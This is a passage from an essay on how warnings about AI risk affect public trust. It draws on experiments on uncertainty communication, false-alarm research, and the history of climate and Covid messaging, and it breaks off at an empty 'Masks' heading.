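In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees which version of a message, so any difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. Some experiments have tested messages about AI, but most of the evidence on trust comes from research on vaccines, official statistics and weather warnings.

### Headlines about extinction

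Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read no headlines. Each of the other participants read five headlines with their opening lines, which were all about catastrophe, all about present harms, or all about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

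The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics would predict. But the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could be chance, with a margin of error that includes falls of up to about 0.2 points. Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title.

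The experiments measured 19 outcomes, including feelings towards AI and willingness to sign a petition, but not trust in the people who give the warnings. The results therefore can't show whether extinction headlines reduced anyone's credibility. The results also concern individual readers and, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, don't show what happens to funding and regulation. Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks that in policy, too, people worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe have often helped each other.

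### An evening at Harvard

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that, of about 180 people present, 89 answered surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

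The change was smaller than those two numbers imply. Participants chose among seven bands, and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which counts as a jump of 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

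Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But an hour spent mostly listening to one side's leading advocate can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The event had no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The results are decent evidence that such an event can change newcomers' views, at least while they are there. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether the audience trusted Soares more or less afterwards.

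### A range or a vague admission

Experts often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether this happens. In the first, one group read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other groups read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperature.

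The researchers combined the results of all four experiments using *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Compared with giving no uncertainty | Numerical range | Vague statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

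Giving a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely affected trust in its source, whereas saying vaguely that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust in both more. Van der Bles and her colleagues suggest that precision stops people from taking an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. The vague wording may also reduce trust because it leaves readers to guess how wrong the figure could be. Single words such as "estimated" and "around" did not reduce trust, but mostly because readers did not notice any uncertainty. "An estimated 10% chance of extinction" would therefore probably sound as firm as "a 10% chance".

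In October 2019 the researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with Covid statistics and 10,519 people. Political opinions made little difference to the pattern. In an experiment on migration figures, people for and against immigration differed in how much they trusted the figures but reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way.

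The experiments tested narrow ranges around measurements of the present. The unemployment range ran about 5% either side of the estimate, and doubling it made little difference to trust. An honest range for the chance of an AI catastrophe is a forecast and might run from below 1% to above 50%. Readers could reasonably conclude from such a range that nobody knows, and the experiments don't show whether they would think better or worse of a speaker who gave it.

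Speakers can also exaggerate uncertainty. In 2025 the CDC, the American health agency, stopped saying that vaccines have no link with autism and said instead that a link could not be ruled out. In an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), people who read the new wording judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the agency less. Saying that a link "cannot be ruled out" claims very little, but these readers took it as a reason for doubt. Alarmed speakers use the phrase about AI takeovers, and dismissive speakers do something similar when they call the evidence on AI risk "unsettled" without saying how strong it is.

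### How people hear "can" and "could"

In a 2013 paper, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková studied ordinary predictions that use "can" and found that they "are extreme, but believed to be probable". Speakers tend to use "can" for the top of the range. If a laptop battery usually lasts two or three hours and once lasted four, its maker will say that it can last four hours, and a buyer may expect four.

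The same thing can happen with Coxon's "could kill everyone". He may have been describing the worst outcome he considered possible, while listeners heard a forecast of what was likely. A claim can be inflated this way without anyone being dishonest. But a speaker who knows how people hear "could", and chooses it because it frightens them without committing him to a probability, is using strategic ambiguity. Companies use the same ambiguity to raise hopes when they say that AI could cure cancer.

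### Confident claims that turn out wrong

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues ran an experiment in November 2020 for *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective and "will significantly drive down the infection rate". The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

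Before the contradiction, the groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but more among people who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34 for each). If you then picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the cautious version would trust the representative more about 60% of the time (50% would mean no difference).

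The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% is outside its range, but it still protected the speaker. The announcements differed in the range, the explanation and the tone, so the experiment can't show which of these protected the speaker, and copying only the range may not give a speaker the same benefit. In the earlier research that Batteux and her colleagues review, investors trusted forecasters less when their confident forecasts failed, but a study of geological forecasts found no such difference.

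Kreps and Kriner (2020) studied responses to Covid projections in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal could shrink that gain or reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty could also reduce trust. Scientists therefore have to choose between a possible loss of trust now and a larger one later if the projection fails. In PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models, but not Republican criticism, erodes public trust*, Kreps advises presenting models as "simplifications of reality" and as best estimates.

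As PsyPost's title indicates, who criticised the models also mattered. Democrats generally defended the scientists in 2020, so their criticism may have hurt more because it was unexpected. If that is the reason, public doubts from a camp's own members are likely to count for more than doubts from its usual opponents, whether or not the argument is better.

### Admitting drawbacks

Frankness can also make a speaker less persuasive in the short term but still earn trust. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this in 2021 with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. When a message disclosed a vaccine's drawbacks, fewer people wanted the vaccine but more trusted the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people want the vaccine more, and it lowered trust.

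Whether the frank message succeeded depends on its purpose. A campaigner who needs signatures quickly would consider it a failure, but an authority that needs people to believe it in the next epidemic has gained something. An AI company may face the same choice between immediate support and later trust when it publishes its model's failures, as may a campaigner who admits the weakest step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

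Balance does not always reduce trust. In a British trial of April 2021, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote persuasive vaccine messages to give benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. Readers found the balanced version no less trustworthy. People with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, the group a persuader most needs to reach, found it slightly more trustworthy.

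### What a few minutes of reading cannot show

Batteux's participants had to imagine that a week had passed between the announcement and the contradiction, when only a few minutes had, and they had never heard of the representative. People who follow the argument about AI have known of some of the speakers for years. They hear replies, choose what to read, and may already distrust the companies or the campaigners.

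Researchers also can't tell from a single exposure whether an effect fades or accumulates. The extinction headlines moved ratings by about a quarter of a point. That hardly matters if the shift disappears by the next morning, but public opinion could change a good deal if part of it lasts and thousands of headlines follow. Researchers could settle this only by surveying the same people again weeks later, or by showing them repeated warnings and reassurances over several months. Even then, trust ratings in a survey may not predict whom people believe in an emergency.

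Vaccine claims can also be checked against evidence quickly, whereas a forecast of extinction by 2036 will remain unresolved for years. Until then, how much trust the forecasters keep will depend on their smaller predictions, such as when AI will write most software or whether AI agents will break into other companies' systems.

### What repeated false alarms do

A false alarm is a warning followed by no harm, whether or not the warning was reasonable at the time. In laboratory experiments published as *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz announced threats and then cancelled them. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing for warning agencies, draws on his work to distinguish the effects of one false alarm from those of many. If people understand why an alarm was false, they usually respond to the next one as readily as before. But warnings about hazards with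 many false alarms become less effective over time.

Residents of Carnation, a town in Washington State, heard sirens warning of a dam failure so often that they stopped leaving. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. It accounts for other differences between places but may have missed some. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports that false alarms made drivers ignore a warning system in some studies and made little difference in others.

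LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, controlled the false alarm rate directly. Nearly 400 students played the manager of a road company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. For some players, a computer advised salting once the chance of frost reached 10%, which made 68% of its warnings false. For others the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%, and at 40% the share of false warnings fell to 53%.

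Players made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. But raising the threshold slightly, from 20% to 30%, did not significantly change how well they decided or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the chance of frost next to the advice improved both. Average trust was also higher when they saw the probability (2.74 versus 2.49 on a six-point scale).

Probabilities can also discourage precautions. In an earlier version of the game, when the chance of frost was around 20% and salting was only just worthwhile, players who saw the probability salted less often than players who did not, apparently because 20% sounded small enough to gamble on. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found the opposite in a similar game. Probabilities worked better than flat recommendations at getting people to take an unusual precaution, because a flat recommendation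 that fails looks simply wrong, but worse at getting people to carry on as normal. Giving both captured most of the benefits, but explaining how the recommendation followed from the risk was no substitute for giving the numbers.

### How many false alarms are worth bearing

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues that people should tolerate far more false alarms than they do. Suppose responding to a warning does 1 unit of harm and an unheeded disaster does 100. Responding to 99 false alarms and one real alarm would then do as much harm as the disaster. So up to 99 false alarms per disaster are worth tolerating, and people should want a warning whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%.

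This assumes that people respond to the hundredth warning as readily as to the first. If each false alarm instead drives away a fixed share, *d*, of those still responding (not the effect size *d* above), a fraction (1 − *d*)ⁿ of people still respond after *n* false alarms. People who stop responding lose nothing to later false alarms, but they are unprotected when the disaster comes. The total loss from the false alarms is (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ)/*d*, and the real warning saves 99(1 − *d*)ⁿ. The two are equal when *n* = ln(1 + 99*d*) / −ln(1 − *d*).

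| Responders lost with each false alarm | False alarms worth bearing per disaster | Share still responding by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100% |
| 1% | 68 | 50% |
| 5% | 34 | 17% |
| 10% | 22 | 10% |

False alarms also raise the threshold for giving a warning. If a real disaster is still to come and each false alarm makes 10% of responders stop responding, a warning today needs about a 10% chance of being right, instead of 1%, to be worth giving.

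False alarms matter even when the disaster is extinction, because they can make people stop responding to warnings. If nobody stops responding, raising the harm of the disaster from 100 units to 10,000 raises the number of false alarms worth accepting from 99 to 9,999. If 10% of responders stop responding after each false alarm, that number rises only from 22 to 65. After 65 false alarms, only about one person in a thousand still responds, so another warning would help few people, however terrible the disaster.

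*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) made a similar calculation for weather forecasters. In its model, people respond less when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. If a disaster costs 100 times as much as a precaution, the usual warning threshold would be 1%. But if the public is moderately impatient with false alarms and forecasters often have strong evidence of danger, the best threshold can rise to about 30%. When strong evidence is rare and people are very impatient, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because hardly anyone responds either way.

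Nobody has measured how many people each false alarm about AI drives away. The road-salting game can't provide this figure because its false alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, far below 99 in 100. If Mackie is right, explaining a false alarm can reduce that number, and LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that giving the probability with the warning can too. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters state the probability and let people decide for themselves, because a forecaster who raises the threshold for issuing a warning is guessing how many false alarms the public will tolerate.

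### The charge of crying wolf about AI

In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. That charge is fair only if someone predicted that those systems would. Many of the supposed false alarms were calls for regulation or statements that a future system could be dangerous, and a year without a catastrophe does not refute either. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong until 2043. But any campaigner who told audiences that current models were about to cause a catastrophe did raise a false alarm.

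The boy in the fable was lying, but someone who honestly warns of a small chance of danger will also usually see nothing happen. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes villagers who treat each such warning as a prediction that a wolf will come, and call the boy an alarmist when none does. If his 5% is right each time and the days are independent, there is a 36% chance that 20 warnings in a row will pass without a wolf. The chance of seeing no wolf falls below 5% only after 59 warnings.

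That defence could also protect a boy who says 5% every day without looking. The villagers can only tell him from a boy who looks by comparing many warnings with what happened, and checking whether wolves come more often on days when the boy gives a higher figure. People who warn about AI can make such checks possible by giving dates and probabilities for events that would come well before any extinction. A warning with neither can't be refuted, but the person who gave it gets no credit when something goes wrong.

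A warning is harder to score when people act on it. If the villagers build a fence and no wolf gets in, the boy will look wrong even if he was right. He can't claim credit for every quiet night either, so he needs other evidence, such as tracks outside the fence. People also differ in what they lose and gain from a warning. Villagers who own no sheep lose an hour's work with each alarm and gain little, so they may sensibly stop coming long before the flock's owner wants them to. Likewise, a researcher who calls for a long pause in AI development doesn't suffer most of the harm if the pause delays a medicine.

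Dismissive speakers who give false reassurance make the opposite mistake, which can do more harm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, which proved unnecessary but was later judged justified, with the lasting criticism that followed failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and elsewhere. The same paper concludes that people most quickly stop responding to alerts when they take each one as a yes-or-no prediction, and proposes presenting alerts as signs of raised risk.

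Counting correct calls would hide the difference between a false alarm and a missed attack. If a wolf attacked on one night out of 100, a boy who never cried wolf would be right on the other 99, but the village would lose its sheep.

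## The record of climate communication

The trust experiments lasted minutes, but people have argued in public about climate change for about half a century. In that time, many forecasts have reached their target dates, and pollsters have tracked public trust in scientists through two scandals.

In a 1989 interview with Discover magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". Scientists, he said, had promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but as human beings who wanted to prevent a disaster they also needed media coverage, which called for scary scenarios and little mention of doubt. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

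Critics have quoted the part about scary scenarios ever since, usually without that last sentence. Schneider (1996) complained in a physicists' newsletter that the economist Julian Simon had attributed to him a sentence he never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon withdrew the quotation but, by Schneider's account, went on quoting him out of context. The full passage is open to two readings, because "we have to offer up scary scenarios" could be a complaint about the media or advice. Schneider's proposed remedies support his claim that he meant it as a complaint. He wanted scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, to back up short interviews with articles and books that include the caveats, and to distinguish objective probabilities from subjective ones.

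### Deadlines and worst cases

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, published a report on warming of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. It found that, at the current rate of warming, the world was likely to reach that level between 2030 and 2052. Keeping warming at or near 1.5 °C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030, and to net zero around 2050. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Three months later Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, describing how her generation felt, said that the world was going to end in 12 years if people didn't address climate change.

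The IPCC gave 2030 as a date for an emissions cut. In the headline it became a deadline for limiting catastrophe, and in Ocasio-Cortez's remark it became the date the world would end. Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, objected in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019) that every half degree of warming matters, but that the IPCC had not found a cliff at 1.5 °C. Ocasio-Cortez later said that only someone with the social intelligence of a sea sponge would take her literally. She may not have meant it literally, but Allen was writing to protesters who treated the deadline as a scientific finding.

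Another inflated claim came from an ambiguous label. Climate modellers use a pathway called RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gases add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". To a modeller the phrase can mean a world without climate policy, but most people would take it to mean what will happen if things go on as they are. In *Emissions – the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that RCP8.5 generally requires a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. It leads to nearly 5 °C of warming, whereas they expected about 3 °C from the policies of the time.

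Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, replied the same day, contrasting their 3 °C with the 3–5 °C that people usually cited. A lower emissions path doesn't rule out high warming, because thawing soils could release more carbon than the models assume. But that uncertainty about how the climate responds doesn't make a fivefold increase in coal use any more likely. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was willing to drop the term "business as usual", though he thought the change "just not very substantive". He is probably right as far as other climate modellers are concerned, since they know how each pathway works, but a mayor who mistakes the highest-emissions pathway for the expected one could spend a lot of money building a sea wall too high.

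Some speakers have predicted dates for climate catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now*, collected 79 such predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster, and about 43% of the 79 had mentioned no uncertainty about the date. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, 81% of scientists' predictions mentioned uncertainty, compared with fewer than half of other people's. Predictions that mentioned no uncertainty were also easier to find online, so the public was more likely to see them.

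Rode and Fischbeck say that the predicted apocalypse is always about 20 years away, since the average was 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 for the 68 made later. But the individual predictions varied widely. At least 37 of the later ones had expired by the end of 2020, so more than half of them gave people 20 years or less. Some warnings are also hard to score, because a point of no return could pass without anyone noticing. Prince Charles, for example, warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted by a certain date. It is easier to fault him for repeating the warning with a new date after the first one passed.

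### Keeping doubt alive

Frank Luntz, a pollster who advised the Republican party, wrote a memo on how its politicians should talk about the environment. He observed that voters thought scientists disagreed about global warming and would change their views if they came to believe the matter was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the ...". Halperin (2013), in *Before Rubio, Before Luntz*, also quotes Luntz's admission that the scientific debate was closing but "not yet closed". This advice is subtler than Halperin's description of conservatives, who he says would "simply deny it was happening". A politician who says that scientists are still uncertain can be literally correct, because scientists are always uncertain about something, and still leave voters thinking that nobody knows whether the planet is warming.

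In a November 2006 interview with Frontline, Luntz said that he had written the passage in about 1997 or 1998, when the science was uncertain, and would no longer write it. This defense is reasonable for the 1990s, since the IPCC had concluded only in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on climate. But the memo also discusses a decision that President George W. Bush made in November 2001, so Luntz was still giving the same advice after the IPCC had found it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the previous 50 years' warming. When the interviewer asked whether people who still called the science uncertain were going down the wrong path, he answered, "No, because I'm a language guy". He did not retract the advice until 2019, when he told Senate Democrats that he had been wrong.

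Officials in Bush's White House also edited a federal climate research plan. Congressional investigators counted at least 294 changes that played up uncertainty or played down the human role in warming. That doesn't prove the officials were following Luntz, who said he never worked for that administration.

Other dismissive speakers made claims as bold as the apocalyptic predictions. Peter Taylor, an English ecologist, wrote in 2009 that glaciers would soon begin to grow and sea level rise would level off, according to RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists. Glaciers kept shrinking and the sea kept rising. Simon wrote in 1995 that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved, and offered to bet that any trend in human welfare would keep improving. Schneider and the biologist Paul Ehrlich named 15 environmental trends that they expected to get worse. Simon declined,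 explaining that he did not bet on physical conditions such as the ozone layer. He had claimed that the environment was improving but would bet only on human welfare. Unless he also withdrew the wider claim, this was a slide from that claim to a narrower one.

People often describe the dismissive side as retreating over the years, from "it isn't happening" through "it isn't our fault" to "it's too late". *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) catalogues 12 arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it, and sorts them by the question to which each is a negative answer.

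| Question | Kind of argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirecting responsibility | Our country produces only 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide |
| Are big changes necessary? | Offering small solutions | Electric planes are on the horizon |
| Is acting worth the cost? | Emphasising the downsides | A tax on flights would hurt hard-working families |
| Is it still possible? | Surrendering | Nobody could reorganise the economy in time |

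Lamb and colleagues classified the arguments and found people using them in combination, often together with outright denial. They didn't follow individual speakers over time, so their catalogue can't show that anyone moved from one position to the next.

They also acknowledge that many of the arguments are partly true and that people may offer them in good faith. A country with 1.8% of emissions can't stop global warming alone. The argument overreaches when the speaker concludes that the country need not cut its share, because the same reasoning would excuse all small emitters, which together produce a large part of the world's emissions. Other speakers argue against a proposal that no one has made. An oil industry official warned of starvation if fossil fuel use "were to end tomorrow", but governments are discussing a transition over decades.

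Calling an argument "delay" can become a way to avoid answering it. A minister who worries that a carbon tax will hurt the poor may be stalling or may be right about the tax. The psychologist Paul Stern argued in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, a reply to Lamb and colleagues, that people who want climate action can delay it too.

### When scientists understate

Scientists can also mislead people by being too cautious. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models indicated. Temperature projections were mostly about right, though those in the IPCC's first report were too high. Brysse and colleagues conclude that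 climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and they fear accusations of alarmism.

They trace part of that fear to an incident in 1992. NASA scientists found high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine compounds over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf for political ends, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011. The 1992 scientists had said only that a hole "could" develop, so their warning was reasonable when they gave it, but they were criticized as if they had said one would.

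The IPCC's 2007 projection of sea level had a subtler fault. Its range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 included melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer seas, but left out any future acceleration of ice sheets sliding into the ocean, because the IPCC had no reliable model of it. The report explained this omission, but someone who read only the numbers would have taken 0.59 metres for the worst case. Individual scientists were soon publishing estimates of up to two metres. The IPCC's 2021 report handled the problem better. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres and added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out.

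Some critics of Brysse and colleagues' thesis take climate change just as seriously as they do. In a 2019 RealClimate post, a scientist thought their examples showed a preference for things that can be calculated rather than a fear of drama. That preference explains the 2007 sea level range at least as well. Others have also exaggerated the finding. A New York Times opinion piece claimed that scientists had got climate change badly wrong by underestimating it. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, a reviewer replied that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

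### The glacier date

The IPCC's best-known error overstated a risk. In one paragraph of a 938-page volume from 2007, the panel wrote that the chance of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high", as Space Daily quotes it. The date came from a glaciologist's remark in New Scientist in 1999, which the campaign group WWF repeated in a 2005 report that the IPCC cited. By calling the chance "very high", the IPCC presented a guess as an assessment.

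In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that its paragraph on Himalayan glaciers relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and did not meet the required standards. It stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century, which the error did not affect. The concession was honest, but it did not tell readers what the mistaken claim had been. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) had to confirm with Christopher Field, a senior IPCC scientist, that the error was the claim that the glaciers could disappear by 2035. Readers who have to guess what was wrong may also doubt other parts of the report.

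The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review, said the errors "did dent the credibility of the process", according to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*. The recommendations included new management, more transparency and more room for alternative views, as PBS reported in *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010). The reviewers examined procedures, not climate science, so their report neither confirmed nor weakened the case for warming, though people on both sides could misuse it as if it did.

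The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) criticised some IPCC authors for attaching "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. A confidence rating is informative only if the claim is specific enough to be wrong. Almost anyone can be highly confident, for example, that warming "could affect" farming somewhere.

### Who lost trust

In November 2009, weeks before the glacier story broke, someone released more than 1,000 stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails showed a conspiracy to manipulate data, and the press called the affair "Climategate". Several investigations found no support for the accusation.

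*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach et al., 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010 and found that belief in climate change, concern about it and trust in scientists had all fallen significantly. It concluded that the Climategate emails contributed to the decline, mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. The size of the emails' effect is uncertain because the same period also saw a bad economy, a new president, less climate news and abnormal winter weather.

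Researchers at Stanford found less damage. The political psychologist Jon Krosnick told the Stanford Woods Institute that 68% of Americans had at least moderate trust in scientists in 2008 and 70% in 2009, and that scientists were overreacting. But a 2009 survey could have caught only the first weeks of the scandal. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020, but trust could have fallen around 2010 and recovered between those dates.

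The Stanford group also asked people in June 2010 what they remembered. About a third recalled hearing of Climategate, but 71% of those could give no details, so only about one American in ten could describe it. Only 9% said it showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. Both affairs seem to have done little lasting public damage. Rode and Fischbeck, who didn't measure trust, feared that failed predictions undermine trust in climate science. The limited damage is mild evidence against that, since dozens of predicted dates had passed by 2020. Steady average trust could still hide growing distrust among conservatives, whose votes a climate law may need.

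### The IPCC's scale

The IPCC tries to prevent some of these misunderstandings with calibrated language, which ties words about probability to stated numerical ranges.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
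| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and authors should choose the narrowest term that the evidence supports. A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, describes the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the experts agree. Confidence is different from likelihood, so someone who tosses a coin can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is only 50%.

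The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people what probability they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports that the answers differed substantially from the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms, even when people could look the definitions up. A later study by Budescu and his colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), covered 24 countries and 17 languages and found that people everywhere interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

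Misreading the IPCC's probability terms can make a reader too calm or too alarmed. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will think there is a 30% chance that the scientists are wrong, when the IPCC means 10% at most. In 2007 the IPCC called it "very unlikely" that the Atlantic's main system of currents would change abruptly this century. Someone who takes that to mean 25% will be far more worried than the IPCC intended.

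Budescu and his colleagues found that printing the range beside the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' interpretations closer to the official ones and helped them distinguish the terms. The improvement held across the countries, and in an American study it did not depend on people's politics or their views on the environment. But it was only partial, and a reader who understands a probability correctly may still not believe it.

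### What carries over to AI

Climate scientists can fill in such a scale because they have measurements and agreed physics. John Tyndall showed in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and thermometers and satellites now record rising temperatures and sea levels. Anyone can check a projection against these records within a couple of decades, as Brysse and colleagues did. AI researchers can measure how long a task a model can complete, but they have no comparable record of AI disasters and no agreed theory linking a model's abilities to the chance of losing control of it. If they called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely", the scale would give the phrase a numerical range, but the estimate would come mostly from judgement. Schneider's rule that scientists should say which kind of probability they are giving therefore matters even more for AI.

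By 2002, Luntz's advice depended on voters not knowing how much scientists agreed about climate change. Experts today do disagree about extinction from AI, so it is wrong to treat someone who says so like a climate denier. But using that disagreement to cast doubt on something investigators have documented, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would repeat Luntz's tactic.

Allen's correction applies to AI harms that build up gradually, such as fraud or lost jobs, because no single date separates safety from disaster. It fits extinction badly, because extinction is all or nothing and there could be a point of no return even if nobody can date it. A campaigner who gives a deadline for AI should say whether it is the last date for acting or the date of the harm, since the "12 years" slogan changed within months from the first meaning to the second.

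The IPCC also has more time than AI assessors do. It publishes a full assessment every five to eight years, and the physics changes little between them, whereas the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling within months. An assessment of AI risk on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that companies had long since replaced, and a careful reassurance about those systems could mislead readers as badly as the 59-centimetre sea-level projection did.

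## The record of pandemic communication

Climate forecasts can take decades to test, but new evidence overtook several official claims about Covid-19 within months. Critics still quote four of them: that masks did not protect the public, that the virus was not airborne, that vaccinated people did not carry it, and that a certain share of the population had to be immune before the virus would die out. Officials who overstate something they believe make a different mistake from those who adjust a claim to steer people's behaviour. There is clear evidence of deliberate adjustment only for the immunity figure.

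### Masks

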